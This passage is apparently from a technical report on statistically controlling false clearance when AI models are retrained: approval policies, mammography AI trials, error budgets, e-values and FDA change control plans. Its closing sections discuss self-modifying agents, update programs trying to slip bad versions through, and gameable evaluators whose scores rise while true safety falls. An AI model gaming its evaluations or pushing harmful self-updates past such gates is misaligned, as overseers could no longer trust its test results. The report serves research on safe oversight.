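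The controlled policies were also slower to approve good changes. In a simulation where every proposal was much better than the current software, average accuracy over the period was about 75% under BAC, 76% under BABR, 77% under Reset and 79% under Blind. Feng and colleagues acknowledged that BAC and BABR could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. They suggested that a regulator who wanted both permanent error control and fast approval should perhaps not rely on a fully automatic policy. Human experts could, for example, do a full review every couple of years, with automatic checks in between.

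### When the world changes too

These policies assume that the patients stay much the same. In the final simulation, the proposed versions were worse than the current one on average but better at certain times. BAC is designed to prevent bad updates, but it approved some of these versions because they looked good when it tested them. Over the whole period, average accuracy was 69% under BAC, compared with 71% for software that never changed.

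*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a more flexible method. It starts with several approval strategies, from approving nothing to approving every update immediately, and gives more weight to those with smaller recent errors. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes slowly enough, the average error stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin.

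None of the simpler strategies did best in all four simulated settings. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable but badly when it changed just after each approval. A cautious strategy designed for hostile conditions did well in that setting but badly in the stable ones. The version of Feng's method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best of the simpler strategies in every setting.

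The method also did fairly well on real records, though the updates were simulated. In one dataset of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients, the software predicted which patients would die in hospital. Without updates, its error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over ten years. Feng's method kept the average at about 0.08. Approving every quarterly update without checking did even better, at 0.075, because retraining usually helped. Feng still considered this too risky, and a developer couldn't know in advance that its updates would help so much.

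The other dataset contained Yelp reviews, and the software had to predict each review's rating of one to five stars. A model trained in January 2008 and then frozen was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars at the end of the ten years. A frozen model's test results therefore remain valid only while its users and their requests stay similar.

Feng's guarantee is also weaker than a limit on false clearance. It controls average error over time, so several good months can make up for a bad one. That may be acceptable for star ratings, but not for a model that gives someone working instructions for a weapon. The method needs the correct answer to be available soon after each prediction, and it needs a limit on how fast conditions change. Attackers who look for weaknesses in each new version would make that limit hard to justify.

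### A breast-screening trial with fixed software

Some AI systems go through trials like drugs do. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned women in southwest Sweden to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or lower, and two read those that scored 10.

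The software appears to have stayed the same during the trial. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues name only version 1.7.0 in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* and report no changes to the trial's procedures. The last woman joined in December 2022, two years before version 2.1 became available to clinics.

The researchers planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined. They could have stopped the trial if the AI-supported group had only 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The actual figures were 6.1 with AI and 5.1 without it, so the trial continued.

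*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, based on nearly 106,000 women. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after screening has missed them, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The plan allowed up to 20% more of these cancers in the AI group, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the AI passed narrowly.

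MASAI meets the sixth premise because the same software scored the mammograms of women who joined in 2021 and in 2022. Radiologists may have changed how they used the scores as they gained experience, but that can also happen with a new surgical tool. A language model developer can also meet the premise by freezing one version throughout a release stage.

But the evidence may arrive after the software is out of date. When the main result appeared in January 2026, version 2.1 had been available for about a year. Lång and colleagues had expected this and planned to store the mammograms so that researchers could test later versions on them. Such tests can show what scores a new version would give, but not how radiologists would respond to those scores.

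Another Swedish trial allowed its software to change. The protocol *Artificial intelligence in large-scale breast cancer screening (ScreenTrust CAD)* names the version the hospital would install first and adds that it would be "updated with future official releases". If an update arrived partway through, the result would be an average over two versions. A good average could hide worse performance by the newer version, which is the one patients would get after the trial.

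### Trials that change midway

Critics could object that drug trials are less rigid than the sixth premise implies. In an adaptive trial, researchers may change the design after seeing early results, perhaps by enrolling more patients or dropping a dose. A platform trial tests several treatments against a shared control group and can add new treatments while it runs.

With these designs, researchers can change a trial and still control its error rate, provided they plan the change in advance. The statistician can then allow for the change when calculating the chance of a false positive. In June 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, endorsed a draft guideline on adaptive trials. Its definition of an adaptive design covers only "prospectively planned modifications" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases E20 guideline to assist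 sponsors in designing adaptive clinical trials*).

But these trials mostly change the number of patients, the choice of treatments or how patients are assigned to them. They don't normally change a drug's formula and count the earlier patients as evidence for the new formula. When a platform trial adds a treatment, that treatment starts with no results. A retrained model is like that new treatment, so the developer may compare it with the current version but must collect new evidence about it.

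Adaptive trials sometimes calculate a separate statistic before and after a change, then combine the two. Suppose a developer did this with equal weights, adding the two values of Z and dividing by √2. If the old version had a Z of 2.5 and the new one a Z of 0, the combined value would be 1.77. That would pass a one-sided 5% test, which requires 1.645, even though there was no evidence that the new version was safe. The combined test can show that at least one version meets the standard, but not that the latest one does.

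### Small updates

Developers can reasonably object that many updates hardly change a model's behaviour. A new version number may not even mean a new model. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) used Transpara 1.7.3, which the manufacturer said had the same algorithm as MASAI's version 1.7.0. If that is right, most of the evidence from MASAI should still apply.

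Similar average scores are less reassuring, because results on individual cases can still get worse. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 was a substantial update, with a changed design and more training data. It gave the top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 642. But 11 cancers lost their top score, and both radiologists had considered three of those at least moderately suspicious.

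The software can fail different people even when its average result hardly changes. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with the top score fell only from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had gained a top score and 24 had lost one. Under MASAI's rules, the women whose cancers lost it would have had one radiologist read their mammogram instead of two.

China's medical device regulator tries to separate small updates from large ones. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a change to the algorithm normally needs a new review. An update that only adds training data needs one if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Comparing with the registered version rather than the latest minor update helps to prevent bio-creep, in which small declines add up over successive updates. But a small test will rarely find a significant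 difference, so the rule rewards companies that collect little test data. Requiring companies to show that any decline is within a narrow margin would be safer.

For rare failures, showing that an update adds few new ones takes as much work as testing the new version from scratch. If a developer gives both versions the same requests and looks for cases where only the new one fails, it needs 299 requests with no such case to show with 95% confidence that these cases make up less than 1% of requests. It could use the same 299 requests to test the new version directly. Comparing the versions saves work only if software can confirm that most answers are identical, so that graders can skip them.

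### Repairs

The strongest reason to retrain is that testing has found a fault. Keeping a dangerous model unchanged just to keep its statistics valid would be perverse. If engineers know why the model failed and can fix the cause, the new version is probably safer, even before it is tested.

After a repair, a pass is stronger evidence that the model is good if repairs usually work. Suppose a successful repair lowers the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, and an unsuccessful one leaves it at 1%. Each version gets a new 299-request test, which a version with the 0.1% failure rate passes 74% of the time and a version with the 1% rate passes 5% of the time.

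| Share of repairs that work | Share of passing versions that are still unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 38% |
| 1 in 4 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 6% |
| 9 in 10 | 1% |

A team that usually fixes the fault can therefore trust a pass much more than a team that keeps making changes it only hopes will work. The developer can estimate its own success rate by testing past repairs, including those to versions it never released, on large sets of new requests. It also has to repeat the tests that the old version passed, because a repair can cause a new fault elsewhere, as happened with the cancers that lost their top score.

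## Error budgets for a sequence of retrained versions

A developer that tests every retrained version at the 5% level will probably clear an unsafe one by chance if it keeps retraining. An error budget caps the total probability of false clearance across the sequence and gives each version a share of that total. It works much like alpha spending, except that each version has its own null hypothesis and needs its own data.

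### What a budget can limit

The strictest kind of budget limits the familywise error rate, which is the chance that the developer ever clears an unsafe version. A looser budget limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of clearances that are false (Patra and Jha, 2026, *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*).

Suppose a developer expects to clear 20 versions over several years. If it holds the familywise error rate to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that it never clears an unsafe version. If it instead holds the share of cleared versions that are unsafe to 5%, about one of the 20 could be unsafe, so this looser budget suits only minor faults.

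### Three schedules

deVadoss compares three ways to set alpha for a system that a developer repeatedly withdraws, changes and submits again. Let α be the chosen limit, here 5%, and αⱼ the alpha for the jth version.

Resetting gives every version the full amount, αⱼ = α. Developers do this when they simply rerun a 5% test after each change.

Halving gives the first version half the budget, the second a quarter and so on:

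αⱼ = α / 2ʲ

The shares of α assigned to the versions never add up to more than α, here 5%. The chance of at least one false clearance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most 5% for any number of versions, even if their results are related.

Alpha-investing treats alpha as money. The developer starts with some wealth W and stakes part of it on each version. A version that passes earns a fixed reward ω, which can be at most α. A version that fails costs the developer its stake:

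- after a pass, Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ + ω
- after a failure, Wⱼ = Wⱼ₋₁ − αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)

The developer can't stake more than its current wealth, Wⱼ₋₁, so αⱼ can be at most Wⱼ₋₁ / (1 + Wⱼ₋₁). Suppose it starts with 0.0475, earns 0.05 for each pass and always stakes half its wealth. It tests the first version at 2.3% and, if that version fails, the second at 1.2%. If the second passes, it can test the third at 3.6%.

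Alpha-investing limits a version of the false share:

expected false clearances / (expected clearances + 1 − α) ≤ α

If the developer expects to clear 16 versions, this allows 0.85 false clearances on average, so at least one is quite likely. But if every version is unsafe, the same formula limits the chance of any clearance to 5%, however many versions the developer tries.

deVadoss simulated 5,000 sequences of 24 versions, each tested on 400 requests against a 5% limit on the failure rate. About 70% of the versions were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

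| Schedule | Sequences with at least one false clearance | Acceptable versions cleared | Average number of versions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 23% | 94% | 16.0 |
| Halving | 1% | 21% | 3.6 |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% | 15.9 |

Resetting did slightly better than alpha-investing on every measure in the table, even though it gives no guarantee for the sequence as a whole. Most versions were good, so the developer using alpha-investing had plenty of wealth and could use lenient tests. Alpha-investing is therefore most useful in a long run of bad versions, when wealth runs low and the tests become strict. In a second simulation, where bad versions failed 8% of the time, false clearances were very rare under all three schedules, and halving still cleared only 21% of the good versions.

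Alpha-investing also gives developers an incentive to cheat. A company could submit a series of trivial changes to a safe model, earn alpha for each and spend it on an easier test for a risky change. The BABR policy in Feng and colleagues' simulations makes this harder because it restores alpha only after a proven improvement.

### The price of halving

Suppose the developer has a total budget of 5%, limits the failure rate to 1% and allows no failures in the test. Under halving, version j must then complete n trials without a failure, where

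0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 / 2ʲ

Each version needs about 69 more trials than the one before, so the fifth needs 643 and the tenth 988. The next table compares halving with a slower schedule, αⱼ = α / (j(j + 1)), whose shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on also add up to the whole budget. In that table, a "good" version fails 0.1% of the time.

| Version | Halving: trials needed | Good version passes | Slower schedule: trials needed | Good version passes |
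|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 69% | 368 | 69% |
| 5 | 643 | 53% | 637 | 53% |
| 10 | 988 | 37% | 766 | 46% |
| 20 | 1,678 | 19% | 900 | 41% |
| 365 | 25,472 | Almost never | 1,473 | 23% |

The slower schedule gives the same guarantee and requires far fewer trials over a long sequence, so a developer that expects many versions has little reason to use the halving schedule. A developer that expects exactly ten versions can give each an error budget of 0.5%, which requires 528 trials per version.

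If the test size is fixed, halving the error allowance for each new version eventually makes clearance impossible. A developer that can run only 643 trials per version could not clear a sixth version, even if it passed every trial. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes the underlying conflict. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total, but improvement eventually stops unless the chances of accepting a good change add up to infinity.

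Larger tests ease this conflict, especially if they allow a few failures. Under halving, the tenth version could be tested on 1,469 trials and cleared with up to two failures. The chance of false clearance would be no higher than if the test required 988 trials without a failure, but a good version would pass 82% of the time instead of 37%.

### Passing alpha on

A developer can keep the strict familywise guarantee without leaving later versions too little alpha if it reuses alpha after a pass. Suppose a version passes at its share of alpha. If it was safe, the developer has made no error and the share is still available. If it was unsafe, the developer has already made an error, and a second one doesn't change whether the sequence contains any. In both cases the developer can use the share to test the next version.

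Under the slower schedule, almost the whole error budget could be carried over to a tenth version after nine passes, so that version would need only 308 trials. If the ninth version had failed, the carried-over budget would be lost and the tenth would need 766 trials. This arrangement suits a developer whose versions usually pass.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, built a method called Dejavu on this idea. It tests whether a controller trained in a simulation may replace one that already works safely in the real environment. The old controller keeps running while Dejavu records what happens and uses those records to estimate the new controller's safety, giving more weight to actions that the new controller would choose more often. Dejavu switches to the new controller only when an upper bound on the expected harm falls below the limit.

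Dejavu reserves some alpha for the versions that follow a failure. It also reuses old records after a failure, which is legitimate because neither the training nor the choice of controllers uses those records. After a long run of passes, the alpha for each test settles at about 65% of the lifetime budget instead of shrinking to zero.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard simulated tasks, such as steering around hazards, with 20 training runs for each. A second simulation, different from the one used for training, stood in for the real environment. Dejavu stayed within its lifetime limit of 10% and earned more reward than the other safe methods. An older method with a similar test was also safe but hardly improved. A method that learned directly in the second simulation earned the most reward but often broke the safety limit.

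Dejavu needs a lot of data and assumes that the environment doesn't change. It would also be hard to use for a chatbot. The weights multiply at every step, and an answer may contain hundreds of word choices, so after a substantial retraining a few recorded answers could outweigh all the rest.

Any such schedule has to number versions by attempt. As *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) explains, if the developer counted only the versions it deployed, it could make small changes to a failed version and retest it at the same share of the error budget until it passed. Counting failed attempts removes this loophole, even if the program proposing the updates is trying to get bad ones through.

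### E-values for unplanned looks

A budget across versions doesn't determine how often the developer may check the results for one version. A fixed-size test doesn't allow for checking a live dashboard every morning, and an alpha spending function requires a planned total. With e-values, the developer can check the results as often as they like without planning a total in advance.

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be understood as the payoff from a bet. A developer starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, against the claim that its model is unsafe. If the claim is true, the developer can't expect to make money. If the developer turns $1 into $20 anyway, either the claim is false or the developer has been very lucky.

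Ville's inequality says how lucky. If E is the running value of the bet and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% alpha, the threshold is 20. The 5% limit holds across all looks, so the developer can check after each request and stop at any time. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) points out that this works without alpha spending or a fixed sample size.

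For a 1% limit on the failure rate, the developer could bet that the true rate is 0.1%. Each safe response then multiplies the e-value by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. The e-value reaches 20 after 332 safe responses in a row. With one failure along the way, reaching 20 takes 587 requests.

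The fixed tests need 299 requests with no failures allowed, or 473 with one, so a developer who doesn't want to decide beforehand how many failures to allow has to do a moderate amount of extra testing. When Patra and Jha simulated studies with 100 looks and no real effect, their e-value method gave a false positive in 2.2% of them, compared with 37.6% for uncorrected 5% tests.

The choice of bet affects how soon a good version clears. A version that fails 0.5% of the time meets the 1% standard, but its e-value would usually shrink with the bet above. The guarantee would still hold, but the developer would probably never clear that version. A bet on a rate closer to 0.5% would work better, as long as the developer chose it before seeing the data.

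### Audits that follow the evidence

E-values also let a tester choose the next question based on earlier answers, which ordinary tests don't account for. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that people often check only 10 to 50 cases and steer towards likely faults as they go.

The method uses two null hypotheses. The first is that the system performs acceptably on every group of requests above a certain size, so rejecting it reveals a fault. The second is that the auditor's search will eventually find a bad group, so rejecting it means the system has passed this audit. Each hypothesis has its own e-value, and the audit stops when either reaches 20. The auditor must finish a set number of cases before testing for a pass, because there is no reliable way to tell earlier that the rest of the search would find nothing.

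Zhou and colleagues applied the method to a language model that extracted facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from 81 clinical notes. The model's answers matched those of human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. In a separate simulation, an auditor given the fault's location in advance could prove the fault with 15 to 25 cases.

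In the simulations, less thorough auditors often passed faulty systems. The mathematics was still correct, because the systems had passed those audits. But a developer could easily present a weak auditor's pass as proof of safety.

Each e-value applies to one frozen version, so Ville's inequality doesn't limit the total chance of false clearance across versions. A new version starts again at $1, and if its threshold is also 20, it adds another 5% chance of false clearance. Multiplying the e-values of successive versions doesn't help, since a large product shows only that at least one of them was safe. The developer still needs a schedule, and can apply it to e-values by setting the threshold for version j at 1/αⱼ. Under halving, the fifth version would need an e-value of 640, which takes 714 safe responses in a row with the bet above.

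### Testing an upgrade slice by slice

An update can improve a model's average score and still make it worse for some users. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, divide the test into slices, such as languages or groups of customers. They release a new version only if test results show that any decline in each slice is smaller than a set tolerance. Otherwise users keep the old version. Because the new version must pass every slice, they don't need to divide alpha among the slices.

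A simulation compared a gate that requires proof that any decline is within a set tolerance with one that releases an update unless a test detects harm. One of 32 slices, each with 512 test cases, had declined slightly more than the tolerance allowed. The harm-detecting gate released the bad update 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the gate that required proof. With a single slice, the harm-detecting gate released it 93% of the time. The rate was higher with 32 slices because the correction for multiple tests made each alarm harder to trigger.

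Searching among candidates caused a similar failure. When the simulated developer tried 100 slightly harmful versions on the same kind of 5% test and released any that passed, it released a harmful one 97.5% of the time. Dividing alpha by 100 cut this to 3.0%. The developer could also search freely on separate development data, then test only its final choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested the gate on real data by training small networks to read handwritten digits and then continuing the training, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. The gate rejected every proposed update because it had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With a 5% alpha, the bound they used gives a margin of error of about 41 percentage points for 36 images, and the tolerance was 3 points. A version exactly as accurate as the old one would need about 6,700 images per digit to pass. More efficient bounds would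 reduce that number, but slices still need far more data than most test sets contain.

Leaving out the slices can be worse. deVadoss considers a system that is allowed to fail on at most 5% of requests. It fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its traffic, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An ordinary audit of 400 requests would clear the system 85% of the time. Judging the small group properly would take about 31,200 requests sampled at random from all traffic, or 312 sampled directly from the group.

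*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) reduces grading by concentrating on cases where the old and new versions disagree. It gives a separate verdict for each slice and spreads a single error budget over an unlimited series of updates, with the kth update's share proportional to 1/k². As with the slower schedule above, the amount of grading each test needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates.

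### Comparing with a fixed reference

An error budget limits mistaken approvals, but bio-creep can happen even when every approval is correct. To prevent it, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping a running total of the decline allowed so far.

If the reference model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the tolerance is one percentage point, any version that truly meets the rule refuses at least 98%, whether it's the second version or the fiftieth.

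A fixed reference becomes too easy to match once the model improves, as with the Baseline policy in Feng and colleagues' simulations. The developer will therefore want to replace it from time to time, and each replacement could restart the decline.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, deals with this through bridge tests, which compare each proposed reference with the one it would replace. If the tolerance for an ordinary version is ε and the tolerances for the bridge tests so far are ρ₁ to ρₖ, the total decline from the original reference can be at most

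ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ

With a tolerance of one point for versions and 0.2 points for each of three bridge tests, the limit is 1.6 points. The bridge tests and the tests of new versions share one alpha budget. Adding the tolerances is valid only if the measure and the mix of requests stay the same, so a developer that rewrites its safety test can't simply add the old tolerances to the new ones.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

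Medical device rules already let companies plan a series of updates in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated possible policies for the FDA's 2019 suggestion, which developed into the predetermined change control plan. A company submits this plan with its application to sell an AI device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without applying again.

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) lists the three parts of a plan: the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. The description covers the changes the company expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from a new scanner. The protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the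 company will control the risks.

A company can't use a plan to change what the device is for, such as by turning software authorised to detect strokes into software for detecting tumours. If the plan doesn't describe a change, or the company doesn't carry it out as the plan requires, the ordinary rules apply, under which a significant change needs a new application.

The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It replaced a final version from December 2024. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) found that the December version differed little from the earlier draft, except that it covered AI in general instead of only machine learning. The guidance applies to all the main routes to market for devices, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). The law firm Knobbe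 Martens notes that it isn't legally binding.

These plans are the closest existing rule to what a developer of retrained AI models would need. They fix the kinds of change, the tests and the pass marks before anyone sees the results. But they don't have to include an error budget. A company could plan ten updates and test each at the 5% level, with no limit on the total chance of approving an unsafe one. The FDA could close this gap by asking companies to state in each plan how many attempts it covers and how they will divide a total alpha among them. A new review after the last attempt could authorise a new budget.

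Afdideh and colleagues also complain that the American and European rules leave companies to choose their own measures and thresholds. Their system, AEGIS, compares each new version with both a fixed reference and the last approved version. They tested it on software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, over 11 rounds of training. AEGIS approved eight versions outright and one on condition of closer monitoring, and sent one to doctors for review. It rejected the last because it detected 43% of cases, below the required 65%.

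In that final round, AEGIS also raised an alarm about the version already in use. Keeping the old version after a failed test is therefore not always safe, and a developer needs a plan for withdrawing both. AEGIS also has a statistical weakness, because it evaluated every round on the same 4,067 patients without spending any alpha. Reusing the same patients makes scores easy to compare, but over many rounds a company could learn which changes happen to suit those patients.

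### Running out of test data

Under halving, the first ten versions need 6,777 fresh requests in total, compared with 2,990 if each gets a new 5%. That's a small number for software that generates and grades its own questions. But if a biologist needed an hour to write and grade each request, the work would take more than three years full-time. Testing against a limit of 0.1% would take ten times as long.

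A developer can sometimes reuse data, as Dejavu does, or use statistical corrections like those that Feng and colleagues studied. Once the model is in use, the developer can also collect new requests from real users, as in a sealed audit. If none of these is possible, the developer should make fewer releases with more changes in each. For example, a company with enough expert-written requests for four tests a year can't honestly certify a new version every week.

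### Counting attempts and versions

The calculations assume that the developer reports every attempt. A company that holds its own reserved test can run it privately on 20 versions and submit only one that passes. It would then report a single attempt with a 5% chance of false clearance, when the real chance could be 64%.

An outsider who handles the test requests can count the attempts, because nobody can run the test without asking the outsider. Lonkar proposes a single controller that numbers every test and never restarts the count, even after the developer rejects a version or changes its training method. A company might still divide one product into several, each with its own budget. deVadoss would prevent this by giving the whole company one budget to divide as it likes, but a regulator must then know which products belong to the company.

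Someone also has to decide what counts as a new version. Under deVadoss's rule, any change to the model, instructions, tools, memory or resource limits counts. This is easy to enforce with a digital fingerprint of the whole system, but correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would then use up alpha. A developer that decides for itself which changes are too small to count has a reason to call most of them small. A better rule would list the exempt changes in advance, as the FDA's plans do, and have an outsider check a sample of them.

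The problem is harder for AI agents that change their own instructions, tools or memory. An agent that proposed one change a day would reach its 365th version within a year, and to keep the familywise guarantee, that version would need 25,472 perfect trials under halving or 1,473 under the slower schedule. *PACE* (2026) observes that such agents usually keep a change if it scores better on a test, without allowing for chance, and proposes acceptance tests that use e-values. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) instead limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse.

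An agent's changes to itself can also affect the tasks it receives next, so a test on past tasks may not apply to future ones. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines e-values with a spending rule for such agents, but leaves open whether the familywise guarantee holds under this feedback.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

A smaller alpha lowers the chance that a model passes by luck, but it doesn't correct a misleading test. If graders never recognise a certain kind of harmful answer, a model whose only harmful answers are of that kind will get a perfect score, whether it is tested in 299 trials or 25,472. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that the measured score can rise with every accepted update while the true score falls.

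Lonkar simulated developers who each tried ten updates, about half of them harmful. A harmful update lowered the true score by 0.10, but the automated evaluator scored every update 0.25 too high, so the harmful ones looked like improvements. A gate that relied on these scores approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, even though its error budget was correct, and larger samples made no difference.

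Lonkar proposes checking some of the evaluator's scores for each new version against a more reliable procedure, such as a panel of experts, and subtracting the largest plausible bias. With that correction, none of the 3,000 runs approved a harmful update, but the gate needed more data to approve good ones. It approved only 66% of the good updates with 5,000 ordinary test cases and 5,000 expert checks per measure, and needed 20,000 of each to approve them all. These figures come from simulated scores, not a real agent. The correction also works only if the experts are right, so it would miss any mistake they share with the automated evaluator.
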